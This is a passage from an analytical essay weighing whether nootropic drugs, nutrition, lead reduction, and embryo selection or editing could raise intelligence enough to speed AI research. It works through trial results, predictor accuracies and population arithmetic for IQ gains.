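Bowman and colleagues asked participants to avoid caffeine from midnight before each session, so they compared the drugs with no stimulant. *Doping im Schachsport* (Wessendorf, 2026), a German review of drug use in chess, describes high doses of caffeine as about as effective as the prescription stimulants. Scientists who drink a lot of coffee may therefore already have much of the benefit.

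*Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in which 39 male chess players took each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days, then played 15-minute games against a program adjusted to their strength. Over all 3,059 games, the drugs made no difference to the results. On all three drugs, players thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time. In the 2,876 games that remained after excluding those lost on time, players scored significantly better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo.

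The second result became the headline of a 2017 press release from the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology (ECNP), *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play*. In it, the team's leader, Klaus Lieb, compares the gain of about 5% to having the white pieces in every game. Wessendorf gives a range of 3.1–5.9% and thinks the gain could be worth half a point in a nine-round tournament, which fits the top of that range.

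But leaving out games lost on time biases the results in the drugs' favor, since the drugs caused some of those losses. The trial suggests the hypothesis that these drugs help people who have plenty of time, but it included no slow games that could test it. Research is more like a slow game than a fast one, so the hypothesis deserves a proper trial, although a scientist who thinks longer about each problem gets through fewer of them.

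A gain of 5 percentage points in expected score between equal players is worth about 35 points on Elo, the rating scale for chess. Wessendorf puts the best chess programs at around 3,400 and Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human, at 2,840. Cheating with a chess program on a phone therefore helps a player far more than taking a drug. Similarly, better software would probably help research more than modafinil. Bostrom and Roache observed in 2009 that the most dramatic improvements in people's effective cognitive performance came from outside medicine, and they singled out computing.

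### Iodine, lead and infant formula

Nutrition and a cleaner environment have a better record than drugs, mostly because they prevent damage. A participant in *SRG 4* put the average gain from programmes against iodine deficiency at 3 to 4 IQ points. Another roughly estimated the effect of lead from survey data on American teenagers. The average level in their blood fell from about 10 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to about 2 in the early 1990s, and the participant thought this might have added 5 IQ points. A further fall to about 1 seemed to have made little difference.

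These are commenters' estimates, not trial results, so the exact figures deserve little weight. If they are roughly right, the gain is 0.2 to 0.33 standard deviations of general ability, which is worth much more than a similar gain on a single memory test for an afternoon. Bostrom and Roache cite economic models in which losing even a few IQ points to lead has significant costs, and they infer that gaining a few points would bring benefits of a similar size. That is a reasonable guess about the value of IQ points, but it gives no reason to think that a drug could raise IQ in someone without lead poisoning.

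An average also does not show who gains. Suppose a quarter of the children in a region lack iodine, and a programme raises their IQs by 14 points. The average for all the region's children rises by 3.5 points, although three quarters of them gain nothing. The programme would not help a typical AI researcher, who probably grew up with enough iodine. If a researcher did not, the harm happened while their brain was developing, and iodized salt in middle age would come too late to undo much of it.

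Unlike genetic selection, nutrition can help people who are already born. But this advantage is limited because the large gains go mainly to children, who need about as long to become scientists as genetically selected children do. Some of them will become excellent scientists when they otherwise would not have. That is a good reason to prevent iodine deficiency, but it will have little effect on AI that arrives within the next ten years.

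Lead is more interesting because the children who benefited from lower exposure have already grown up. Americans who were teenagers in the early 1990s are now around fifty, and younger ones also grew up with less lead in their blood. Many people in these age groups work on AI. If the estimate of 5 points is roughly right, a mild form of the accelerator claim may already have come true, though lead paint wasn't regulated for that purpose.

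Improving on an adequate diet is much harder. In the 2008 piece, Bostrom suggested adding nutrients to infant formula to help the brain develop. In *Effect of nutritionally modified infant formula on academic performance*, Verfürden, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) tested this idea by tracing 1,763 adolescents who had taken part in seven randomized trials as babies in England. Some had received modified formula, with changes such as extra nutrients, iron or fatty acids, and the others a comparison formula. The researchers found no benefit to later school results from the modified formulas.

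Researchers have a similar dispute about the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century. According to a participant in *SRG 4*, the psychologist Richard Lynn thought better nutrition was the main cause, while James Flynn doubted that nutrition had contributed much since about 1950. If Flynn is right, the rich countries where most AI research happens got most of the gains from better food before the field of AI existed.

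### Why Bostrom expected more from genes

Bostrom expected larger gains from genetics partly because a change to an embryo can shape how the brain develops, whereas a change to an adult can only adjust an existing brain. His 2014 book makes this argument about gene therapy, but it seems to apply equally well to drugs, which he said might achieve some of the same effects in adults.

He had given a deeper reason for doubt much earlier, in *Are there smartdrugs?* (1999), a post to an online mailing list. If some simple chemical change made people more intelligent, evolution would probably have made it already. The exceptions are changes whose drawbacks mattered more to our ancestors than they do to us. A drug might make the brain use more energy, which is a serious problem only when food is scarce. Or it might improve one ability, such as abstract thought, while weakening another, such as awareness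 of one's surroundings.

Bostrom then found a gap in this argument. Evolution should bring the average level of each brain chemical close to the best level for the population, but the best level for one person depends on the rest of that person's brain, so many people will be some way off their own best level. A drug could help those with too little of a chemical and harm those with too much, and a trial on a large mixed group would show no average effect. He suggested first finding the people who respond well and then testing the drug on them.

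The knapsack trial fits this prediction fairly well, since the drugs affected different people very differently. Roberts and colleagues mention a related hypothesis, that both too little and too much of the chemicals these drugs act on impair thinking. But the trial also suggests that Bostrom's remedy would be difficult, because ordinary cognitive tests did not identify who would benefit. He proposed that people could experiment on themselves, but Roberts and colleagues summarize an earlier meta-analysis which concluded that users of modafinil and methylphenidate may overestimate their performance. If the people who do best without a drug are also the ones it harms, finding the good responders would help science less than Bostrom hoped.

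The evolutionary argument applies less to genetic selection. Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book that everyone may carry hundreds of slightly harmful mutations, which evolution removes only slowly because each has so small an effect. Someone choosing among embryos can favour those with fewer of these mutations, without having to find an improvement that evolution missed. A drug that acts on a few chemical systems in an adult cannot combine hundreds of tiny gains in this way.

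Drugs may have a poor record partly because few people have tried to develop them for enhancement. Bostrom and Roache pointed out that regulators license drugs to treat diseases, so a company would struggle to get approval for a drug that only helped healthy people. Every licensed drug that had some enhancing effect began as a treatment for a disease, and academics found it hard to get money for research on anything other than treating disease. The failure of a few repurposed stimulants is therefore only weak evidence that a drug designed for enhancement would fail.

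### Whether any known drug meets the 1% condition

None of the drugs in these trials is completely safe, so none meets Bostrom's condition as he stated it. Wessendorf lists a fast heartbeat, high blood pressure and insomnia as typical side effects of stimulants, with psychotic symptoms in very rare cases and some risk of dependence. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* (2025), a review of the use and misuse of such drugs, reports clinical concerns about healthy people who take stimulants without a prescription. Modafinil has less potential for abuse than the other two drugs, according to Roberts and colleagues, but it also had the smallest estimated effect.

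These drugs also don't improve every mental ability. Methylphenidate helps most with recall and sustained attention, which are useful to a student before an exam, but trials have not shown that it helps people solve new problems. The surveys Wessendorf cites range from under 5% of students in Zurich who had ever used stimulants for their studies to an estimated 20% of students in Germany who had used some such drug in the previous year. Scientists are unlikely to adopt a drug with real side effects almost universally, and they probably shouldn't.

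Nobody knows whether any of them increases a researcher's output by 1%. A gain that small is hard to detect, even in a trial. If scientists' yearly output has a standard deviation of half its average, which is probably too low, a simple trial would need about 40,000 scientists on the drug and another 40,000 on a placebo to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference. The trials in this field have had dozens of participants and lasted for hours or days.

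The evidence is therefore compatible with either a 1% benefit or a 1% loss from modafinil. But the trials make it unlikely that the drug has a benefit large and broad enough to bring AI noticeably closer by itself. Even if a drug fully met the 1% condition, it would save at most about 1% of the period during which researchers took it, or roughly five weeks in ten years.

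## Genetic selection: how large the gains could be and when they would arrive

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2014) estimates how much parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos. The estimates range from about 4 IQ points, for a small addition to ordinary fertility treatment, to more than 100, for a technology that does not yet exist. Bostrom's book of the same year uses the same numbers.

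### Choosing the best of ten

Embryo selection adds a step to in vitro fertilization (IVF). Gwern Branwen's *Embryo selection* describes the procedure. Doctors take eggs from a woman and fertilize them, then remove a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. They rank the embryos by polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on the trait the parents care about. They implant the top-ranked embryo first. If it fails, they try the next one, until a healthy child is born or no embryos remain.

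Clinics already test for single mutations, and those tests are much more decisive than polygenic scores for intelligence. Porneso (2026) explains in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that people with a particular mutation in the HBB genes develop sickle cell anemia. No variant affects intelligence that strongly, and a polygenic score only shifts the odds.

The average gain over picking an embryo at random is:

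gain = r × SD among siblings × expected best of n

Here r is the correlation, among siblings, between the score and the trait it is meant to predict. The SD (standard deviation) among siblings measures how much children of the same parents differ. The last term is how many SDs above average the highest of n random draws from a bell curve tends to be. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

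Shulman and Bostrom used an SD of 7.5 points and in effect set r to 1. The 7.5 can be derived from a study cited in *SRG 4*, which estimated that common genetic variants explain about half of the variation in adults' fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Roughly half of that genetic variation occurs between children of the same parents, because each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes. Selection can therefore act on about a quarter of the total variance of 225 (15 squared), which is 56.25, and the square root of that is 7.5. Multiplying 7.5 by the expected best draw gives 4.2 points for the best of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten and 18.8 for the best of a hundred.

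The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) compares a gain of 11.5 points to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. It also says that the gap between the least and most intelligent of ten siblings might be as much as 23 points. That gap is twice the gain because the lowest of ten is as far below average as the highest is above it, so companies can make the same selection sound twice as good by advertising the gap.

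Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds only about 7 IQ points, and no ordinary IVF patient has a hundred. The gain rises in direct proportion to the predictor's correlation with the trait (r), so most of the progress since 2014 has come from better predictors.

### How accurate the predictors are

An r of 1 would mean knowing the effect of every common variant exactly. According to *SRG 4*, the genetic predictors of 2014 explained 1–2% of the variation in intelligence. Variance explained is the square of r, so 2% means an r of 0.14.

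A measured r such as 0.14 needs a different SD. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points is the SD of only the part of intelligence that comes from common variants, but published accuracies are correlations between a genetic score and people's IQs. They should be multiplied by the SD of IQ among siblings, which is about 10.6 points if siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5. Using 7.5 would understate the gain by about 30%. With an SD of 10.6, selecting the best of ten embryos in 2014 would have gained at most 0.14 × 10.6 × 1.54, or 2.3 points.

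Genetic predictors of intelligence have improved because geneticists have studied many more people. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, describe the two main scores. One comes from about 270,000 people who took intelligence tests, and it predicts about 5% of the variance in adult intelligence. The other comes from three million people who reported how long they stayed in education. Schooling is only a rough proxy for intelligence, but this score predicts up to 9% of the variance because its sample is more than ten times as large. Lin and Plomin combined the two scores and predicted 12% of the variance in intelligence among British twins in early adulthood, using one twin from each pair so that no two participants were related.

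But parents choosing an embryo are comparing siblings, and scores predict less well among siblings. People with high scores tend to have parents with high scores, who may also provide a more educated home. People also tend to marry others like themselves, and groups with different ancestry may live in different conditions. These patterns can make a score predict better in the general population than within a family. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) estimates these between-family effects from the difference between the two kinds of prediction.

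Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, studied 4,968 British children whose parents' genetic scores they knew or could infer. A child's own score for educational attainment still predicted IQ after they adjusted for the parents' scores, but much more weakly. They also split that score into a part related to cognitive ability and a part related to other things that keep people in school, such as personality. The non-cognitive part had no detectable direct effect on IQ, so a good deal of what a predictor of educational attainment captures is of no use for choosing a more intelligent embryo.

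The geneticist Sasha Gusev writes in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that publicly available scores for IQ explain 4.9% of the variance, an r of 0.22. The calculation for ten embryos is then 0.22 × 10.6 × 1.54, or 3.6 points, less than a third of Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

Private companies have better scores. Herasight, an American embryo-screening company, reported in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* that its score explained 16.4% of the variance in fluid intelligence in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. It also tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings. The Biobank's intelligence test is short and therefore noisy, which makes measured associations weaker than the real ones. After correcting for this noise, the within-family association between the score and general ability is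 about 0.45.

| Embryos | Perfect score for common variants | Best private score (r = 0.45) | Public scores (r = 0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 12.0 | 5.9 |

Gusev is less optimistic about the maximum gain. He simulated 100,000 families using the best predictor that studies of this kind could ever produce, and found a gain of about 6 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. The best private predictor already seems to exceed this ceiling. Part of the disagreement may be over whether to count gains in real ability or in test scores. If the short test has a reliability of 0.6, a predictor that correlates at 0.45 with real ability correlates at only 0.35 with test scores, and the gain falls from 7.3 points to 5.7.

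The gain also depends on how much of the variation in intelligence comes from genetic variants that the scores can capture. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate of 20% for adults, but in their own sample they estimated 46% at age 4 and 56% at age 16. With a perfect predictor, selecting the best of ten embryos would add 7.3 IQ points if the share were 20% and 12.2 if it were 56%. Shulman and Bostrom's assumption of a half is therefore toward the top of this range.

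### What a couple would get

An average gain of 7.3 points would move a child from the middle of the population to about the 69th percentile. This is larger than any gain found in drug trials on healthy adults, and it would last for life. But with an r of 0.45, most of the difference between siblings remains unpredictable, and about three times in ten the chosen child would have a lower IQ than a randomly chosen sibling.

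The average gain of 7.3 points also depends on the best embryo becoming a baby. If each transfer has a 60% chance of producing a birth, the couple sometimes has to use its second or third choice, and the average gain falls to about 5.9 points. Couples with few embryos lose more, and those who need IVF because of their age often have few.

Doctors also want to pick the embryo that looks healthiest under the microscope, which may not be the one with the highest score. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compares these two ways of choosing, using scores for breast cancer risk rather than intelligence. The embryos chosen typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. Parents who select for intelligence and several diseases at once face the same trade-off, because one embryo is seldom the best on every measure.

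It will take years to find out whether selection has worked. Lin and Plomin found that their score predicted almost nothing about ability in infancy, a modest amount in childhood and much more by early adulthood. A company that tested its first customers' toddlers would therefore see little difference even if its predictor were excellent. For now, the evidence has to come from adult siblings.

### The companies' claims

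Two companies sell embryo predictions that include intelligence, and Scott Alexander's blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how they entered the market. Nucleus Genomics partnered with Genomic Prediction, which tests embryos only for health risks. Parents could send the raw data to Nucleus, which would predict other traits, including height, IQ and handedness. Herasight then launched with an IQ predictor that it said gave a gain of 6 to 9 points, and accused Nucleus of selling misleading and unreliable predictions.

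Herasight's range is close to what the formula gives for about six to twenty embryos at the company's reported accuracy. The lower end is more realistic for most couples.

At first sight, Nucleus now claims a larger gain. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) refers in its headline to a 14-point gap between a couple's embryos, and *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives the figure as 14.3 points among ten embryos. If this is the difference between the lowest and highest predictions, the gain over a random embryo is half of it, or just over 7 points. That would require an r of about 0.44, nearly the same as for the best private score. The figure is therefore possible, but it depends on the accuracy of Nucleus's predictor, which Herasight had disputed.

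In December 2026, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reported that Nucleus screens for around 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts traits. Nucleus's slogan is "Have your best baby." Porneso writes that professional organizations have called such companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided on the subject. The breast cancer study also advises against routinely choosing embryos by polygenic scores alone, because nobody has established the long-term effects on children's health.

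Critics are right that doctors shouldn't present genetic selection as a proven treatment, but it could still raise average IQ by a few points. The accelerator claim depends on the size of that gain, and Gusev's figure of 6 points is not very far from the companies' 6 to 9. None of these gains would produce the population of von Neumanns that Bostrom imagined.

### Many generations in a laboratory

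A single round of selection can only pick the best combination of genes that two parents happen to produce. Plant and animal breeders get much further by crossing the best offspring and repeating the process. In people, each round would take a couple of decades, but in 2009 Shulman described a way to repeat selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. *Iterated embryo selection*, a topic page on the EA Forum, credits him with the idea in its current form.

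As *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes the 2014 paper, the procedure has four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

If every round chose the best of ten embryos with a perfect predictor and gained 11.5 points, nine rounds would add just over 100 points in about four and a half years. Later rounds should gain less, because embryos that have all inherited the good variants no longer differ in them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore treated 65 points for five rounds and 130 for ten as upper limits. With a predictor whose r was 0.45, it would take 14 rounds to add 100 points, even if the gains didn't shrink.

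Shrinkage would occur, and the predictor would probably become less accurate too. Many of the variants in a polygenic score are markers that have no effect themselves but are usually inherited with a nearby variant that has one. Each round of making eggs and sperm reshuffles the DNA and separates some markers from those variants. A laboratory could end up selecting efficiently for markers that no longer predict the trait.

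One commenter on *SRG 4* objected that biologists add up the effects of single genes, although the effect of one gene depends on which others are present. Others replied that simple addition explains most of the heritability, and pointed to height, for which about 9,500 variants together accounted for 29% of the variance. That is a good reply for siblings, who differ by ordinary amounts, but it is less reassuring for a child 100 IQ points above average. On a bell curve, only about one person in 75 billion would score that high, so geneticists have no examples to check whether the effects still add up.

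Repeatedly crossing siblings' eggs and sperm would also cause inbreeding. Shulman and Bostrom suggested starting with many donors or devoting some of the selection to removing harmful recessive variants. With many donors, the final child would be only distantly related to any of them, which Shulman and Bostrom concede could reduce the appeal to parents. A woman could use her own egg with sperm from the selected line, but her child would get only about half of the gain if the genetic effects are additive.

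The main technical obstacle, according to the EA Forum page, is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Biologists have bred mice from eggs made this way. In a human embryo, the cells that later become eggs or sperm first appear about two weeks after fertilization and then migrate through the body, as the biologist Azim Surani explained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *In Vitro–Derived Human Gametes as a Reproductive Technology* (2023). A laboratory has to imitate that development closely, including the chemical marks on DNA that determine which genes are active. Iterated selection would have to repeat this process perhaps ten times, and errors would accumulate with each round.

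tsvibt thinks that this biology is almost all that is missing. The *FAQ* says that geneticists most likely already know enough about genes and intelligence to make a future child likely to have a world-class intellect. The formula gives some support for this. If r is 0.45, each SD of the score is worth nearly 7 points, so a child 45 points above average would need a score almost 7 SDs above average. The best of a hundred siblings is less than 2 SDs above. Present knowledge might be enough, but only with a method far more powerful than choosing among one couple's embryos.

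### How many parents would use it

A gain to individuals affects research only if enough individuals have it. Shulman and Bostrom set out the possible effects in a table, which combines four techniques with three levels of use. In shortened form:

| Share of parents | Best of 2 (4 points) | Best of 10 (12 points) | Best of 100 (19 points) | Iterated selection (100+ points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
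| About 0.25% | Negligible within a generation; the controversy matters more | Negligible within a generation; the controversy matters more | A noticeable minority in the most selective jobs | Enhanced people dominate elite science, law, medicine and engineering |
| 10% | A slight advantage for a minority | A large share of Harvard undergraduates; the next generation dominates demanding professions | Enhanced people dominate science, law, medicine and engineering | "Posthumanity" |
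| Over 90% | Learning disabilities much rarer; later, more than twice as many people above high IQ thresholds | Substantial growth in education and income; later, many times more people at the top | Scores typical of eminent scientists at least ten times as common | "Posthumanity" |

Current selection, with a gain of 6 or 7 points, falls between the table's first two columns, which show gains of about 4 and 12. Far fewer than 10% of parents use it. If a tenth of parents did and their children gained 6 points, the average for all children would rise by only 0.6 points, though the number of exceptional people would rise by a larger proportion. Selection among a hundred embryos requires eggs made in a laboratory. With existing technology, then, the table shows dramatic effects only if a large share of parents use it.

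Surveys suggest that few people would use genetic selection. The EA Forum page reports that between 13% and 28% of people approved of embryo testing for intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that Americans had also been wary of IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978. According to Bostrom's slides, *Genetic Interventions*, 18% of Americans said in 1969 that they would use IVF if they were infertile, and 53% said so in 1978, after the birth.

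This comparison is encouraging for the technology but not a close match. IVF gave infertile couples a child they could not otherwise have. Fertile couples who select for intelligence would have to go through hormone injections and egg collection, and pay a large bill, for a few IQ points that they may never notice. Bostrom's slides show that Americans' approval depended strongly on the purpose. In 2004, 68% approved of embryo selection to avoid a fatal childhood disease and 58% to avoid a cancer that strikes in adulthood, but only 28% for strength or intelligence.

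Selection for intelligence may nevertheless spread through disease screening. According to the *FAQ*, the two uses require almost identical technology and differ only in which genes matter. Couples who have already paid to have their embryos' DNA read can get a prediction of intelligence for little extra money, which is roughly how the arrangement between Nucleus and Genomic Prediction worked. This could make selection common among IVF patients, but it would do less to draw other couples into IVF, unless the disease screening were itself good enough to persuade them.

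### Why mid-century

In his 2014 book, Bostrom estimated when genetic selection would affect society by adding three delays: 5 to 10 years to gather the data for a useful predictor, 10 years for enough parents to start using it, and 20 to 25 years for the children to grow up and become productive. The total is 35 to 45 years. Counting from 2014, the first large enhanced generation would start work between 2049 and 2059, which is why he gives a mid-century date.

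The total applies to a large group. A few children conceived as soon as the predictor was usable would start work ten years before the rest. The total also assumes ordinary IVF, and Bostrom expected a longer wait for techniques that need eggs made from stem cells.

The data-gathering went about as Bostrom expected. According to *SRG 4*, Stephen Hsu had estimated very roughly that geneticists would need data from a million people to understand how genes relate to intelligence. They never got a million people to take intelligence tests, so they used schooling as a proxy. By 2025, 11 years after Bostrom's book, a company was selling a predictor that would raise a child's IQ by several points if parents used it to choose the best of ten embryos. That was about a year after the end of Bostrom's range.

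If uptake takes ten years from 2025, which looks optimistic, and the children need another 20 to 25 years to grow up, the first large enhanced generation will start work between 2055 and 2060. Each of them would have gained perhaps 6 IQ points. Ordinary embryo selection could therefore do little to accelerate AI, because the gain is fairly small and would help only if AI were still undeveloped in the second half of the century.

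Iterated selection would bring larger gains, but even later. According to the EA Forum page, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus is that the first baby from an egg or sperm made from stem cells will be born by 2033. Adding Bostrom's last two delays gives 2063 to 2068 for a technique that uses such eggs once. Running ten rounds safely would take more research. Regulators would probably also want to see some of the earlier children grow up healthy, which could add decades.

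Money is going into the missing step, mostly for other reasons. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* names three start-ups trying to make human eggs or sperm in the lab: Conception, Ivy Natal and Gameto. The companies present the technology as a treatment for infertility and a way for same-sex couples to have children related to both of them. The Center, which campaigns against such uses of genetics, found no indication that any of the three plans iterated selection, but it reports that Conception recognizes its work could allow large-scale selection and editing of embryos.

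### Editing instead of selecting

Editing could in principle avoid using many embryos or many rounds of selection. Branwen's *Embryo Editing* (2016) lists its advantages over selection. A laboratory can edit a single embryo, whereas selection requires several to choose from. If an implantation fails, a couple using selection must try again with a lower-scoring embryo, but edited embryos would all have gained about the same amount. Editing can also introduce variants that neither parent carries.

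Raising intelligence by gene editing is difficult because it would take many edits. According to Lin and Plomin, even the strongest common variants each explain less than 0.05% of the variation in cognitive ability. For a variant with a frequency of 50%, that corresponds to less than half an IQ point per copy. Adding 15 points would therefore take more than 30 successful edits to the strongest known variants, and probably far more, since most variants are weaker. The laboratory would also have to know which variants cause the difference. Selection can use markers, because an embryo that has the marker usually has the causal variant too, but editing a marker has no effect.

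Safely editing many genes in an embryo at once is still a future possibility, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The review also notes that making heritable changes to human embryos with CRISPR, the most widely used editing tool, is illegal in the United States and about 70 other countries, largely because of safety concerns. At least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would work on embryo editing, but their aim is to prevent inherited disease, which may require correcting only one gene. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, worries that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. For intelligence, parents can buy only selection among their own embryos. Even if a laboratory learned to make dozens of safe edits by 2035 and the law allowed it, the first edited children would not start work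 until 2055 or later.

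## From higher ability to more research

If everyone gained 3 IQ points, nearly twice as many people would have IQs above 145, even though the gain would hardly change any one person's life. This is the best reason to think that modest enhancement could noticeably speed up research. The argument holds only if people with IQs that high do an outsized share of research and can find jobs as researchers.

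### The arithmetic of the top

On a bell curve, about 0.135% of people score above 145, which is 3 SDs above the mean. If everyone gains 3 points and test makers keep the old scale, 145 is only 2.8 SDs above the new mean, and about 0.256% of people exceed it. That is 1.9 times as many. Larger gains and higher thresholds give larger multipliers:

| Gain for everyone | People above 130 | People above 145 | People above 160 |
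|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | × 1.6 | × 1.9 | × 2.3 |
| 6 points | × 2.4 | × 3.5 | × 5.0 |
| 12 points | × 5.1 | × 10 | × 22 |

Enhancing a minority of people can greatly increase the number with very high IQs. Suppose a tenth of people gain 12 IQ points and the rest gain nothing. The enhanced tenth then has about ten times its usual number of people above 145, while the rest of the population has its usual number. The total rises to about 1.9 times its usual level (0.9 + 0.1 × 10.3), although the population's average rises by only 1.2 points. Embryo selection with today's best predictors might add about 6 points, so if a tenth of parents used it, their children's generation would have about 25% more people above 145.

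These multipliers assume that the spread of scores stays the same. If the average rises by 3 points because the lowest scorers catch up, the spread shrinks. A fall in the SD from 15 to 14 would cancel the whole effect on the share of people above 145, since 145 would again be 3 SDs above the mean. For this reason, programmes against iodine deficiency probably add few people at the top.

### Differences within the top 1%

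In 2009, users of the online forum LessWrong discussed Bostrom's argument that a tiny improvement in every scientist's cognition would greatly increase research. One user vaguely remembered reading that, above a certain level, differences in intelligence have little to do with performance in science or anything else, and suspected that more energy, a stronger will or less need for sleep would help scientists much more.

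Another user replied with results from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which psychologists began in 1971. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the study, which follows more than 5,000 people in five groups. Four of the groups took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, at about age 12. Because the exam is meant for people five years older, it is hard enough to separate children who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age.

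According to the reply, people in the top quarter of the top 1% earned doctorates and patents at about twice the rate of those in the bottom quarter, and had tenure at leading American universities at about six times the rate. The user thought the tenure figure might only show that the higher group was better at competing for a fixed number of jobs, and gave more weight to the patents and doctorates.

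If the test scores corresponded exactly to IQ, a typical member of the top quarter would have an IQ of about 145, and a typical member of the bottom quarter about 136. The rate of patenting therefore doubles over roughly 10 points, in a range where the threshold theory predicts no difference. Some of the increase may be due to other advantages of high scorers, such as better teachers or parents who cared about science.

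One such advantage is that high scorers get more education. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* addresses this by comparing people who stopped at the same level, whether a bachelor's degree, a master's or a doctorate. The researchers followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years. At each level, people with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This removes only part of the problem, because doctorates from different universities can be very different, but it does rule out the simplest explanation, that a high score gets someone into graduate school and has no effect after that.

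Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, studied a still more selective sample from another American talent search, 259 people whose childhood scores put them in about the top 1 in 10,000. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents. These rates are very high, although most of the group had neither.

Their record in academic jobs is less striking. Makel and colleagues found that 4.3% had tenure at research-intensive universities. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports 4.1% for two less selective SMPY groups. Those groups were older and had had more time to get tenure, so the comparison is unfair to the more selective sample. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every measure of success keeps rising steeply with test scores.

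### People whom universities have already chosen

Extra ability might matter less among scientists, who have already passed many tests of ability, than among clever 13-year-olds. A drug for scientists would act on this selected group, and enhanced children would have to compete with its members before they could do much research.

McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest*, followed SMPY's fifth group, 714 students who in 1992 were in the first two years of doctoral programmes in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) at leading American universities. After 25 years, 152 of them had become what the researchers called STEM leaders. Most qualified by getting tenure at a research university, but 75 publications or 20 patents were also enough.

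The leaders had not done significantly better than the others on the GRE, the American graduate admissions test. They differed more in personality and in how much they worked. In their mid-thirties, the men who became leaders worked 56.5 hours a week and the other men 49.4. For women, the figures were 51.9 and 46.0.

One participant in the LessWrong exchange had offered to bet that GRE or IQ scores would predict scientists' productivity. That participant would have lost on these results, but the test was a poor way to settle the bet. The average score on its mathematical part was 742 out of 800, and nearly a third of the men got full marks, so it could not show which of them was best. The admissions process also hides part of the effect, because departments that accept students with lower scores usually do so for other strengths, which tend to compensate.

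A harder test does separate people at this level. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, studied all 4,710 people whose last appearance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, was between 1981 and 2000. Participants try to solve six new problems, each worth seven points, and fewer than half win a medal. Higher scorers went on to produce more mathematics publications and receive more citations. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments.

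Olympiad scores reflect training and enthusiasm as well as ability, and Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of a score is innate. A child born from an embryo chosen for a high IQ would not automatically get the years of practice. But the results make it hard to believe that ability stops mattering at the level of a good graduate student.

*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* gives similar evidence. It compares 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% on a single test before they were 13 with 586 students from top-ranked American graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties, the two groups had been about equally successful, even though the graduate programmes had chosen their students about a decade later and with far more information.

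### Why Nobel laureates can look like slow starters

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the reverse in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*. They reviewed data on more than 34,000 of the world's best adult performers in science, music, sport and chess, and concluded that those who reached the very top had usually done worse when young than those who finished just below them. For example, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less impressive citation records early in their careers than 1,595 nominees who never won.

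Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes a reply by Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population. He says the relationship reverses only because the comparison is limited to an elite. A scientist might get a nomination for brilliant early work or for a breakthrough at 50, but scientists who did neither are not nominated. Among nominees, weaker early work therefore goes with stronger later work, even if starting well helps everyone.

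Güllich and colleagues partly accept this. They note that teenagers who compete at international junior championships are 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach the senior ones. Most senior champions still come from the much larger group who were not junior stars. They also report that children in the top 1% on cognitive tests and adults in the top 5% of earners are 99% different people. That figure is high partly because the second group is five times as large as the first. It would be 80% even if every one of those children became a top earner.

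The review gives a good reason not to select future scientists too early. It provides much less evidence about what would happen if the same people were cleverer, because none of the people studied gained or lost ability.

### What IQ tests miss

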